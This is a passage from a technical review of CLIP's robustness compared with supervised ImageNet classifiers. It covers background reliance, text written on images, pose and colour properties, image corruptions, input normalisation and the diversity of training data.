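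Wang and colleagues chose the photos this way deliberately. They point out that earlier tests focus on the weaknesses of ImageNet models, and ImageNet-A is the clearest example. CounterAnimal has the opposite bias because it focuses on CLIP's weaknesses. It is good evidence that CLIP has spurious features of its own, but weak evidence that CLIP relies on backgrounds more than classifiers do. A fairer test would choose the pairs of backgrounds before running any model.

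### How much of the drop comes from the background

The hard photos may also be harder for reasons unrelated to the background. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) used a segmentation model to cut out the animals and place them on plain grey. This reduced the gap between easy and hard photos from 15.0 to 8.5 points for OpenAI's ViT-L/14, so more than half of it remained when the images showed little besides the animal.

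*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) attributes even less of the gap to backgrounds. Its method groups similar parts of an image, blocks CLIP from using each group in turn, and measures how much the match with the predicted class weakens. An error counts as background-driven if the parts that matter most lie outside the animal. CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photos and 46.6% of the hard ones, but background-driven errors explain only about one percentage point of that 14.5-point difference. In most errors, CLIP confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

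This method may underestimate the effect. If CLIP scores two similar animals almost equally, a little grass in the background could change its prediction even though most of the evidence comes from the animal. Removing the background, as Rubinstein and colleagues did, would catch such cases, which could be why they found a larger effect.

Agarwal and colleagues built a benchmark, COVAR, to control the background directly. They took 50 ImageNet photos from each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model to put each object in 20 settings, such as a beach, a railway track and a kitchen. This gave 33,000 images. They then varied the scale, viewpoint, rotation and other properties to bring the total to 396,000.

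CLIP ViT-B/16 was on average 23.8 points less accurate on the new backgrounds than on the original photos, with drops ranging from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. Both sets of photos show the same animals, so differences between animals cannot explain the drop, although mistakes by the editing model could explain part of it. The benchmark compares 18 versions of CLIP only with one another, so it measures CLIP's reliance on backgrounds but not whether supervised classifiers rely on them less.

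*From What to How* (2025) tests whether models can tell real members of a class from images that contain only something associated with it. CLIP did this better than linear classifiers. It did worse when a class name had two meanings, such as "crane", or when an image contained misleading text.

### Words written on the image

CLIP fails most clearly when images contain text. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* includes a version of ImageNet in which every photo has the name of a wrong class written on it in eight places. A supervised ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 68.7%, probably because the writing covers part of the object. The accuracy of CLIP with a ResNet-50 fell from 59.9% to 22.6%, and it predicted the written class 40% of the time.

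Training on captions is a likely cause. The words on a shop sign or book cover often appear in the caption too, so reading them helps CLIP match images with text. Reading is much less useful for predicting ImageNet labels, so a classifier trained on ImageNet is less likely to learn it. Training on captions can therefore make a model rely on some spurious features as well as reduce its reliance on others.

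### Size, colour and pose

Most robustness tests change many things at once. In *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) instead used ImageNet-X, which labels ImageNet's own test photos for properties such as an unusual pose, colour or background. They compared 51 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 ImageNet models by plotting each model's accuracy on the photos with a given property against its accuracy on all the photos.

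This is effective robustness with the whole of ImageNet-X as the reference test. CLIP was ahead of the other models on six of the ten properties:

| Result for zero-shot CLIP | Properties |
|---|---|
| Ahead | Smaller objects, larger objects, colour, shape, texture, subcategory |
| About level | Background |
| Behind | Pose, partial view |

Fine-tuned CLIP models did better than zero-shot ones on the tenth property, pattern. The extended study, with 84 zero-shot CLIP models, reached the same conclusions.

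CLIP may do well on ObjectNet without being especially good with unusual poses, so its large lead there may not conflict with the ImageNet-X result for pose. Besides showing objects from unusual viewpoints, ObjectNet changes the backgrounds and the source of the photos, while ImageNet-X's photos all come from the same source. Most of CLIP's lead on ObjectNet also disappeared when Shi and colleagues added a second reference test.

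CLIP's robustness also depends on the source of its training images. CLIP models trained on LAION did better on unusual shapes, while those trained on OpenAI's data did better on pose and background. Models trained on 80 million, 400 million or 2 billion LAION images followed the same trend, so training on more LAION images did not change which properties were difficult.

Tu and colleagues also tested whether CLIP classifies images by shape or texture when the two conflict, as in a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. CLIP's answers matched the shape more often than other models' did, which should help with sketches, since they keep the outline but lose the texture. They suspect that this preference comes from training CLIP to match images with text. It may instead come from the many drawings in LAION, since texture is a poor clue in a drawing. Fine-tuning on ImageNet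 weakened the preference, which is consistent with either explanation.

### Noise, blur and artificial styles

ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of computer-made damage to ImageNet's test photos, including noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness* compares supervised and CLIP models with similar networks:

| Network | Supervised, ImageNet (%) | Supervised, ImageNet-C (%) | CLIP, ImageNet (%) | CLIP, ImageNet-C (%) |
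|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 39.2 | 59.9 | 26.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.4 | 44.1 | 62.3 | 32.1 |
| ViT-B/32 | 78.7 | 50.8 | 63.4 | 40.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 84.2 | 60.1 | 68.4 | 43.9 |

CLIP is less accurate than the supervised classifiers in 59 of the 60 combinations of network and type of damage, all except snow with ViT-B/32. But CLIP is also less accurate on undamaged photos, and on this benchmark its effective robustness is comparable to theirs rather than higher, as it usually is.

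Stylized ImageNet is a more surprising case because it changes the style of the image, using a computer to replace the textures in each photo with those of a painting. Supervised models again have higher raw accuracy. With ViT-B/16, for example, the supervised model scores 36.4% and CLIP scores 25.8%. On ImageNet-R, which includes real paintings and cartoons, CLIP leads with the same network by 77.8% to 50.9%. A change of style is evidently not enough to give CLIP an advantage, and the style may also need to be one that people post online.

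The benchmark paper suggests that CLIP may do well on natural shifts partly because its training data contains similar images. Removing test images that resembled a sample of that data lowered accuracy on ImageNetV2 but raised it on Stylized ImageNet. This check can mislead because the removed images may also be the easy ones. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues instead removed training images that resembled test images, CLIP kept most of its lead.

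### Input normalisation

In *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025) looked for a technical reason for CLIP's weakness under noise. They ranked 1,174 published models by ImageNet accuracy, then added random noise to the photos and ranked the models again. Among eight models with the same ViT-B/16 design, the four supervised ones rose in the ranking and the four that began as CLIP models fell.

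Changes in rank exaggerate the difference. One supervised model rose 90 places even though it fell from 81.8% to 60.9%, while a CLIP model dropped 74 places after falling only from 85.9% to 70.8%. All four CLIP models had also trained on ImageNet's labels, so this comparison provides little evidence about zero-shot CLIP.

Kim and colleagues trace much of the weakness to input normalisation, which subtracts a fixed number from each colour value in an image and divides the result by another. OpenAI's CLIP divides by about 0.27, whereas many supervised vision transformers divide by 0.5. Noise of size 0.1 therefore becomes 0.37 for CLIP and 0.2 for the others. They prove that the smaller divisor can make the worst-case effect of noise up to 1.91 times as large.

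The proof assumes that the rest of the network is equally sensitive in both cases. Dividing by a smaller number also enlarges the real contrasts in the image, so the ratio of signal to noise stays the same, and a network could in principle adjust to this during training. The experiments are more convincing. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned several models to recognise breeds of cats and dogs, using each kind of normalisation, and tested them on noisy photos:

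| Earlier training | Accuracy with CLIP's normalisation (%) | Accuracy with the 0.5 normalisation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, OpenAI's data | 70.2 | 77.3 |
| CLIP, LAION-2B | 54.0 | 75.6 |
| Supervised, ImageNet | 88.2 | 89.2 |
| Supervised, ImageNet-21k | 91.9 | 92.6 |
| Image-only (MAE) | 72.7 | 75.2 |

Changing the normalisation helped both CLIP models, especially the one trained on LAION, but they remained at least 11 points behind the supervised models. Captions probably don't explain all of the remaining gap, because MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images and uses neither captions nor labels, did no better than CLIP. The supervised models were trained with AugReg, a recipe that heavily alters the training images, and this may have prepared them for noise.

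### Whether diverse training explains the pattern

The range of visual styles in CLIP's training data explains part of this pattern. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP only on photographic images, it lost much of its lead on drawings and paintings, which are common on the web. CLIP has no lead on noisy or artificially stylized images, which fits the same explanation if such images are rare in web data.

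Style explains the results for backgrounds much less well. A training set could include photographs, clipart and paintings of polar bears and show snow in nearly all of them. A model would need to see polar bears in different settings, and collecting more web images may not supply enough such examples. For ViT-B/16, increasing the training data from 400 million to 2 billion LAION images reduced the accuracy drop on CounterAnimal only from 20.9 to 20.0 points. Filtering helped more, as models trained on the DataComp and DFN datasets had drops of 16.1 and 14.4 points. Larger networks also had smaller drops.

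The evidence suggests that variety of styles in the training data doesn't explain CLIP's robustness to unusual poses. OpenAI's data and LAION both contain many styles but lead to different results, and removing drawings from LAION left CLIP's effective robustness on ObjectNet about the same. Kempf and colleagues controlled which styles each of their models was trained on, so those models would allow a more direct test. Testing their CLIP models and classifiers on unusual poses, new backgrounds and noisy photos would show whether training on sketches and clipart helps with anything besides other styles.
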